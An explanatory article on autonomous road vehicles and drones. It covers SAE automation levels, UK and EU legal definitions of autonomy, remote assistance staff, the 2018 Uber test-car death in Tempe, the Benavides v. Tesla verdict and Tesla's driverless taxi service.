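# Driverless vehicles and autonomous drones: safety, liability and oversight as human labour is removed

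## What makes a vehicle or drone autonomous

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that drives itself for all or part of a journey, with nobody steering or braking. An autonomous drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that flies itself with little or no help from a pilot on the ground. Both are in daily use. Passengers in several American cities ride in taxis with an empty driver's seat, trucks carry freight with no driver in the cab, and delivery firms and armies fly drones that hold a course on their own.

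Traffic law, insurance and aviation rules developed around machines with one person at the controls, who watched for danger, reacted to it and answered for the result. Software now does much of the watching and reacting, but employees still ride along during testing, remote staff help vehicles that cannot proceed, and crews dispatch and repair the machines. What these people do and how many of them there are affect how safe the machines are, who should pay when a machine hurts somebody, and who can spot a fault and halt a fleet.

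For these questions, the useful meaning of autonomy is independence from human labour. A machine is autonomous to the extent that it does its job without people working to keep it going. Its degree of autonomy can be measured from staffing records. A car with a driver uses an hour of human work for every hour on the road. If one person in an office looks after thirty cars instead, each hour of driving takes two minutes of that person's time.

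Autonomy in this sense does not require much intelligence. According to the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a reference document from the engineering association SAE International, driverless airport shuttles have existed for many decades. They can run without a driver because physical barriers keep everything else off their course. A car that drives itself on an open road in the rain needs far more capable software, and it may still need a person in the seat. Autonomy here also differs from the self-government that lawyers and philosophers mean when they call a person autonomous, since a driverless taxi goes where a customer and a dispatcher send it.

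### The driving task and the six levels

Engineers, regulators and accident investigators mostly describe automated road vehicles using terms from the SAE document, which they usually call J3016. It defines the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task") as the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing a destination or departure time. An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for as long as it is engaged.

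Nearly every such system has an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions its designers built it for. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away along one prescribed route. A system's level does not specify its operating domain, so an airport shuttle and a city taxi can both be level 4 even though they drive in different places.

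Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. Either a person takes over, or the vehicle comes to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Ideally, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder and calls for help. A stop in a traffic lane can also qualify, depending on the fault and the road, so a minimal risk condition may be less safe than its name suggests.

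The levels divide these jobs between a person and a system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, after an alert or an obvious fault | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
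| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, although SAE gave that name only to level 1 and called the pair "driver support". A level 2 car may steer and keep its distance for hours on a motorway, but the person behind the wheel remains the driver, even when not paying attention, because the design relies on that person to notice what the system misses. Most of the automation on ordinary roads is supervised in this way. China's industry ministry puts the penetration rate of level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

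The main change comes at level 3, where the system takes over watching the road. The person may look away but must stay awake, be fit to drive and respond to an alert. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. SAE compares noticing the alert to hearing a telephone ring, which does not require watching the telephone. At level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone to respond, so everyone on board can be a passenger and may sleep, and the vehicle can also travel empty.

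These two steps save very different amounts of labour. Level 3 frees the driver's attention, but a haulier still pays somebody to sit in the cab or, in an arrangement the 2021 document allowed for, to wait at a remote desk ready to take the controls. Level 4 removes the need to keep a qualified person on call to drive each vehicle.

SAE International's 2026 edition of the taxonomy, issued in September, has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels. It now describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. The wording excludes a need for human driving but leaves room for plenty of other human work.

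The manufacturer assigns a system's SAE level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. The levels also do not measure safety. SAE says that level 4 is not "better" than level 2, and that a system is not unsafe merely because it fails to meet a level's definition. Regulators have nevertheless used the levels in their rules. China's new standard, which Global Times describes as mandatory from July 2027, applies to level 3 and level 4 systems and requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. This requirement adds a safety threshold that the levels lack, and the Chinese authorities have attached safety reviews and confirmatory testing to it.

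### Safety drivers, remote assistance and remote driving

A safety driver is an employee who rides in an automated vehicle to watch it and take over if necessary. A vehicle's level of automation depends on its design, so having a safety driver does not change it. SAE International calls it incorrect to classify a test car as level 2 merely because somebody supervises a system that its makers intend for level 4. This convention helps engineers describe a product, but it is a poor guide to how much human labour a vehicle uses, since a car with a safety driver needs at least as much human work as an ordinary car.

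Remote staff can do two different jobs. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. SAE gives two examples. In one, a car cannot find a way around unexpected road works, and the assistant supplies a new path. In the other, a car has stopped for an object in its lane, and the assistant identifies it through the cameras as an empty bag. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving task from a distance, steering and braking in real time. SAE does not count remote driving as automation, and each hour on the road still takes an hour of a person's work.

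Remote driving and remote assistance also differ in what happens when the connection fails. A remote driver has to react at the speed of traffic, so a lost or delayed signal leaves the vehicle without a driver. A vehicle with remote assistance should be able to operate safely without the connection. Interiano (2026) made this argument for Aurora, which develops driverless freight trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey. He wrote that Aurora's assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If no assistant responds, he wrote, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility similarly told the senator that the onboard system in its driverless passenger vehicles can reject, adjust or delay what an assistant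 proposes. Both companies were describing their own designs, and neither reply includes test results.

Remote assistance still requires human labour, and Aurora staffs it around the clock in 12-hour shifts. Markey asked how often vehicles request assistance, and for any internal policy on how many vehicles each assistant covers. Interiano answered that the frequency varies and gave no ratio. May Mobility replied that its figures were not comparable with other companies' and could mislead. Without such numbers, outsiders cannot calculate how much human labour these fleets need. The industry seems to expect the job to last. AVSC (2026), a consortium that writes voluntary guidance for automated vehicles, published a best practice in August on how to train, assess and retrain remote assistants, with advice on their screens and well-being.

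### Why SAE advises against the word "autonomous"

In its 2021 edition, SAE International listed "autonomous" among terms to avoid, together with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Robotics researchers had long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Casual use then broadened the word to cover anything automated. SAE's main objection is that this broader use obscures whether a vehicle relies on communication with somebody outside it. SAE says a system that relies on outsiders for important functions should be called "cooperative".

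SAE had a further objection to the word "autonomous", because autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance, and even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. SAE also objected that people used the word inconsistently. Some reserved it for level 5, others applied it to every level, and some American state laws applied it to roughly level 3 and above.

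SAE prefers the word "automation", which it explains, citing the Oxford English Dictionary, as the use of electronic or mechanical devices "to replace human labor". So although SAE objects to "autonomous", its preferred term still includes the idea of independence from human labour. Legislators continue to use "autonomous" and have written their own definitions of it.

### Two legal definitions

Under section 1 of the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if it "is being controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

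The second condition depends on what people are doing and why. A clerk who follows a taxi's position on a map to plan the next pick-up is not watching with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle can also count as autonomous with a person within reach of the wheel. Elsewhere the Act provides for a "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle, in position to control it, but is not controlling it. This wording puts the legal line close to SAE's line between levels 2 and 3, because SAE also distinguishes waiting for an alert from monitoring. A further test under the Act is whether a vehicle can travel in this way "safely" and "legally", which may depend on the place and circumstances. The Act's rules on responsibility build on these concepts.

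European Union law defines autonomy differently for drones. Under Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which governs drone flights in the EU, an operation is autonomous when the aircraft flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. Whether the pilot is paying attention does not matter. If a pilot could take over at any moment but is reading a newspaper, the flight is not autonomous under the EU definition. The same flight is autonomous under the British wording, because the equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it.

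If equipment on board controls a machine and it meets the EU wording, it also meets the British one, because nobody can be watching it in order to intervene when nobody is able to intervene. Many other machines meet only the British wording. Each law governs its own kind of machine, but the contrast shows that a detail of the equipment can decide whether a machine counts as autonomous. A working "return to base" command takes a drone out of the EU category, even if the pilot never uses it. A stop button in a car changes nothing under the British wording unless somebody is watching the road, ready to press it.

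### Three machines put to the test

A taxi with nobody at the wheel may carry an employee in the front passenger seat who watches the road and holds a stop button. In SAE's scheme, the taxi is level 4 if its maker designed the system to handle every failure itself, even with the employee aboard. If the design relies on the employee to notice hazards, the taxi is level 2 and the employee is a driver. A bystander could not tell the two designs apart. SAE's category of remote driver can include people inside the vehicle, such as someone in the back seat who holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks and releases it to make the car stop. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the taxi is not travelling autonomously under either design while the employee is monitoring it in order to intervene at once, although it might be capable of doing so. If the employee's only duty were to help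 with luggage, it would be travelling autonomously. By the measure of labour nothing has changed in either case, because the company still pays one person for each car, as an ordinary taxi firm does.

An empty car that sends questions to a distant person is harder to classify as autonomous. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied car operated by the driverless-taxi company Waymo stopped for a school bus that was loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, records that the car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

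Waymo classes this system as level 4, and the agent's mistake does not affect that, because the agent supplied information and the software did all the driving. The NTSB account does not suggest that the agent was watching the car in order to intervene, so the car would count as travelling autonomously under the British wording. Under the EU wording, its status depends on whether the agent had any means of stopping it, which is unclear from the account. Under SAE International's stricter terms, a car that needs an outsider's answer before it can proceed looks cooperative rather than autonomous.

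The episode also shows a weakness in the assurance that a vehicle checks the advice it receives. A driving system can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, but it has much less information for checking the answer to a question it sent because its own perception was inconclusive.

The third machine is a delivery drone on a programmed route, with a standby pilot who does not steer but can order it to hold, return or land. Because the pilot can intervene, the flight is not autonomous in EU terms. Under the British wording, it is not autonomous if the pilot follows the flight closely, ready to act, but it can still count as autonomous if the pilot only waits for an alarm. SAE's levels apply only to road vehicles, though a pilot waiting for an alarm has much in common with the person in a level 3 car. These classifications don't measure how much labour the operator has saved.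 An operator with one standby pilot for each drone has made the job easier without removing it, whereas an operator with one pilot for twenty drones has removed most of it. A rule that requires a pilot for each drone therefore limits the saving, whatever the aircraft can do.

### What developers give as their aims

In public statements, companies often give reasons other than saving wages for building these machines. Aurora's stated mission is to deliver the benefits of self-driving technology "safely, quickly, and broadly". Interiano lists fewer crashes, injuries and deaths on American roads first among those benefits, along with the efficient movement of people and goods. May Mobility cites safer, more livable cities and cleaner, more accessible transit.

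Aurora says in its reply that it has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. The reply does not include two familiar arguments for driverless trucks, lower labour costs and a shortage of drivers.

Regulators and engineers are blunter than the companies. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), from the US aviation regulator, states that the purpose of automation in aviation is to simplify operations and "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions". That is close to saying that aviation should need people less, although the same passage also mentions using the strengths of both humans and machines, and the FAA's concern there is efficiency and safety rather than payrolls. SAE most plainly explains automation as the replacement of human labour, but this defines what the technology does and attributes no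 motive to anyone who builds it. The companies were answering a senator who had asked whether their remote staff were sober, rested and properly trained. They had good reason to discuss safety and little reason to mention any wages they hoped to save, so their silence about wages in these letters is weak evidence about motive either way.

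## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: an employee paid to watch

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was driving itself. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel, alone in the car. Herzberg was the first person killed in a crash involving an automated test vehicle that had a safety driver on duty to prevent crashes.

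The test car in Tempe had about as much human oversight as an automated car can have, with one person inside watching only that car and able to steer and brake. Developers pay for this oversight because they expect a system under test to make mistakes. In Tempe, the person watching did not catch the system's mistake.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from data that the car recorded and Uber supplied. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact.

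| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
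| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

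The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it. The company knew about the hazard and relied on the safety driver to deal with it.

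Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits (the main one was 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g), the system delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard, and the safety driver could take over, although the system gave her no alert. At the speed it was travelling, the car covered about 60 feet in that time. If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after the delay, the system would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at about 0.92 g on that road.

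The Volvo also had factory-fitted driver assistance that could warn of a collision and brake for pedestrians. Uber's installation switched this off whenever the automated driving system was engaged. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course. In its tests, a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the systems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to run both together.

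### Where the safety driver was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's gaze. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about a second before it. She spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down there. One of those glances, on an earlier lap of the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

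The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The estimate allows for the curve before the site, where drivers rarely look beyond their own lane. Streetlights lit the crossing. In a later police test, an officer saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and looking for one.

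Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet on which Uber's safety drivers logged events, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). If so, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame for the distraction. She eventually pleaded guilty, so no jury decided between the accounts.

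### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a job like this tends to go wrong. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers often see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. This leaves the operators with the tasks the engineers could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

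Taking over is difficult because control skills fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something has already gone wrong. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has to act at once after a long spell of doing nothing must decide with very little information.

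Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the largest investment in operator training.

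She also argued that when a failure develops within a few seconds, the automatic response must be reliable, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Uber's design did nearly the opposite by pausing the automatic response in an emergency to give a person time to act.

Faded skill is a poor explanation for the Tempe crash, since the NTSB ruled out Vasquez's driving experience and training as factors. The half-hour limit does not explain much either. Vasquez's show was already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply wear out during the trip. The limit itself was also overstated. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step round a clock face for two hours and reported occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps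 after the first half-hour but still caught most of them, so "impossible" was too strong a word.

Trust built up over many uneventful trips better explains the operator's loss of attention. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Over the previous year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The NTSB calls the loss of attention that comes from such trust "automation complacency" and says it gets worse as a system fails less often.

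In one experiment that the agency cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while a computer monitored the gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose computer had been consistently reliable were much worse at catching its failures than people whose computer varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures well in either case. Complacency in that experiment depended on having another task. A phone gives a bored safety driver one, and telling the driver to keep watching does not make the job less dull.

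Research on takeover times also suggests that a distracted person would find it hard to do what Uber's design required. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). People took longer to resume control when they were holding a device or doing another visual task, and they responded sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert or no alert. Much of this work used simulators, where participants know they are being observed, so real drivers may respond more slowly than these studies suggest. Uber's car gave its audible alert 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for anyone to react.

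### One employee instead of two

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company said the new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, still used two people.

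The second employee had been a second observer and, in the NTSB's view, had reminded the driver what the job was. A driver would also find it much harder to watch television for half an hour beside a colleague. Uber could have replaced some of that supervision with the cameras it had already installed, but its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Company policy made this a firing offence, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

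Arizona checked even less. A March 2018 executive order required developers testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement on safety and legal compliance. Cars with a person on board were exempt, so Uber did not have to file a statement. The state treated a safety driver as sufficient protection without asking how the company kept that driver attentive. Federal guidance invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them.

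The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's test unit had no safety division or formal safety plan at the time. The agency also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

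Visual Expert, a site that analyses accidents, objects that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own account of how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The objection has some force, because the NTSB calls prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and an employer can plan for a typical effect. But the agency can consistently hold that people are poor monitors and that this monitor's inattention came immediately before the crash. Its finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault, which federal rules keep out of its investigations.

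Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it put two people in each car again. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. Uber's engineers knew which crash they were simulating, so this is weak evidence about how the software would have handled other hazards.

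### The prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The criminal case took five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but wrote that the video of the crash probably misrepresented events and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

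Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so the case went back to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Safety advocates objected that the charge left out her employer and the company that designed the vehicle, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea, a court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the term. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road. One of her lawyers, Albert Morrison, replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, such a crash was only a matter of time, Billeaud reported. Morrison also told the court that the state government, Uber,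 Vasquez and Herzberg shared responsibility, according to 12News.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, questions whether anybody in Vasquez's position could reasonably have responded instantly, and classifies the car as level 3. That classification would help her considerably, since the person in a level 3 car may look away until the system signals them to take over. However, the NTSB described the system as intended for level 4. Whatever the car's level, Vasquez's job gave her a duty to watch the road, because Uber's procedures required its safety drivers to do so constantly, with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

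### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for cases in which an automated system fails and the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

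Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the employee paid to watch the car. Other people at Uber had designed the one-second delay, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and decided to leave the passenger seat empty.

Her own conduct fits Elish's idea less well. She could have switched off the automated system at any moment by braking or steering, and she had a clear view of the road. The 2 to 4 seconds estimated by the NTSB is a short time, but drivers often have no longer when somebody steps into the road. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, Arizona law forbade drivers to watch television, and a poster in the company's garage warned against looking at a phone, as True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes. She would have been a much clearer example of Elish's idea if she had been watching the road and reacted half a second too late.

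Uber faced some consequences, since it paid a settlement and lost its Arizona testing programme. Vasquez and several people at Uber each had a realistic chance to prevent the death, so this is not a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible. The stronger complaint is that the criminal case addressed Vasquez's lapse but not the management decisions that made such a lapse likely and deadly. Polk may have had sound legal reasons for clearing the company, but without knowing them, outsiders cannot tell whether her office considered Uber's move from two employees in the car to one.

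## Tesla: from supervising owners to cars without controls

Tesla's customers must watch the road themselves when they use its driver assistance, without the pay or training that Uber gave its safety driver. In 2025 Tesla also started a taxi service, at first with an employee in every car. In September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot brake if they notice a danger.

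### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the American site Electrek.

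Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep their eyes on the road. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, and that its marketing, including the name Autopilot, encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have maintained both arguments on appeal.

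Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. After the verdict, it said that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car could have prevented the collision.

In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. It could blame both because drivers and makers answer to different legal standards. A driver is negligent if he fails to take reasonable care, and reaching for a phone at 62 mph is clearly such a failure. A maker is liable if its product was defective and the defect helped to cause the harm. If a maker should expect its customers to stop paying attention, their inattention does not automatically excuse the maker, because a reasonable design would allow for it. A civil jury can therefore divide the fault between a driver and a company, whereas prosecutors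 charged one person after the Tempe crash and cleared the company.

The jury valued the losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owes about $43 million of that. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, for a total of about $243 million.

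Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the cap in Florida law. The saving would depend on which compensatory figure the court tripled. Three times Tesla's own share is just under $130 million, which would reduce the punitive damages by about $70 million. Three times the jury's full valuation of the damages is about $387 million, well above the punitive award, so Tesla would save nothing.

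Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer ones (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The lawyers' argument is stronger where a maker can prevent the misuse cheaply. Having to add a camera that checks the driver's gaze, like the one Uber added after Tempe, would hardly stop anyone from developing driver assistance. The business groups' argument is more persuasive when applied to the size of the punitive award, which is more than four times Tesla's share of the losses.

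In its latest filing, Tesla again blames the driver's recklessness rather than any defect, as Curley (2026) reported on 9 November in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The court had not ruled by then. Florida's legislature may also change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit makers' liability for advanced driver assistance stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

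### Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets as well as motorways. Despite the name, the version in customers' cars is driver assistance and needs constant supervision. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the remote staff of seven developers, says Tesla has a history of misleading consumers with names like this one.

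The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. A year later NHTSA opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and steered into the wrong lane. An investigation can lead to a recall, but opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

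These systems save no labour, since every car still has a person in the driver's seat who can brake. They erode that person's attention, for the same reasons that made Uber's safety driver a poor safeguard. Tesla holds that the driver agreed to supervise and is responsible for failing to. That describes the agreement fairly, but Tesla also designs the system, chooses its name and decides how insistently the car prompts the driver to pay attention.

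### The taxi service in Austin

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with a small number of Model Y cars. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but an employee in the front passenger seat watched the road and could stop the car. In September 2025 Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips on motorways. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in some cars with no employee on board, while keeping employees in the others.

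Tesla told Senator Markey that it had run "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. For the first seven months, an employee watched every ride, ready to step in, so "fully autonomous" can only describe the design of the software during that period.

Tesla's fleet has grown quickly. By mid-November 2026 it had about 1,307 taxis registered in Texas, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). About 573 Cybercabs were on the road in Austin, but most of the Texas fleet were still modified Model Ys. The service ran in five Texas cities and three in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still put a supervisor in each car.

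There is little public data on the cars' safety. Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA between the launch and the middle of January 2026, and marked its descriptions of them confidential. Every passenger ride in that period had an employee on board, so the count cannot show how the cars perform without one. Without the descriptions, outsiders cannot tell whether the software or another driver was at fault in each crash.

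By September 2026 Tesla was claiming a million miles of unsupervised driving, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*. That distance would show whether a system often has minor collisions, but it is far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. International Business Times Australia reported that the Cybercab had no major incidents in its first two months, but gave no source.

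In September 2026 a member of the public asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the request. Its notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, an attentive employee in the car could have corrected the speeding each time.

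### Remote driving as a last resort

Tesla's reply to Senator Markey, dated 26 March 2026 and published with Interiano's, describes how the company's remote staff help a taxi that gets stuck with no employee on board. The staff, in Austin and Palo Alto, respond when the car signals for help or a rider asks for it. They can advise the car, change its path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and unlock its doors.

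If all of that fails, staff can drive the car remotely. Tesla wrote that they may take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the system then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla gives the stricter condition that the car must be stationary. The software also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting a command. Tesla argues that a car in an awkward position is a hazard, and that driving it remotely is quicker than waiting for a police officer or Tesla employee to reach it.

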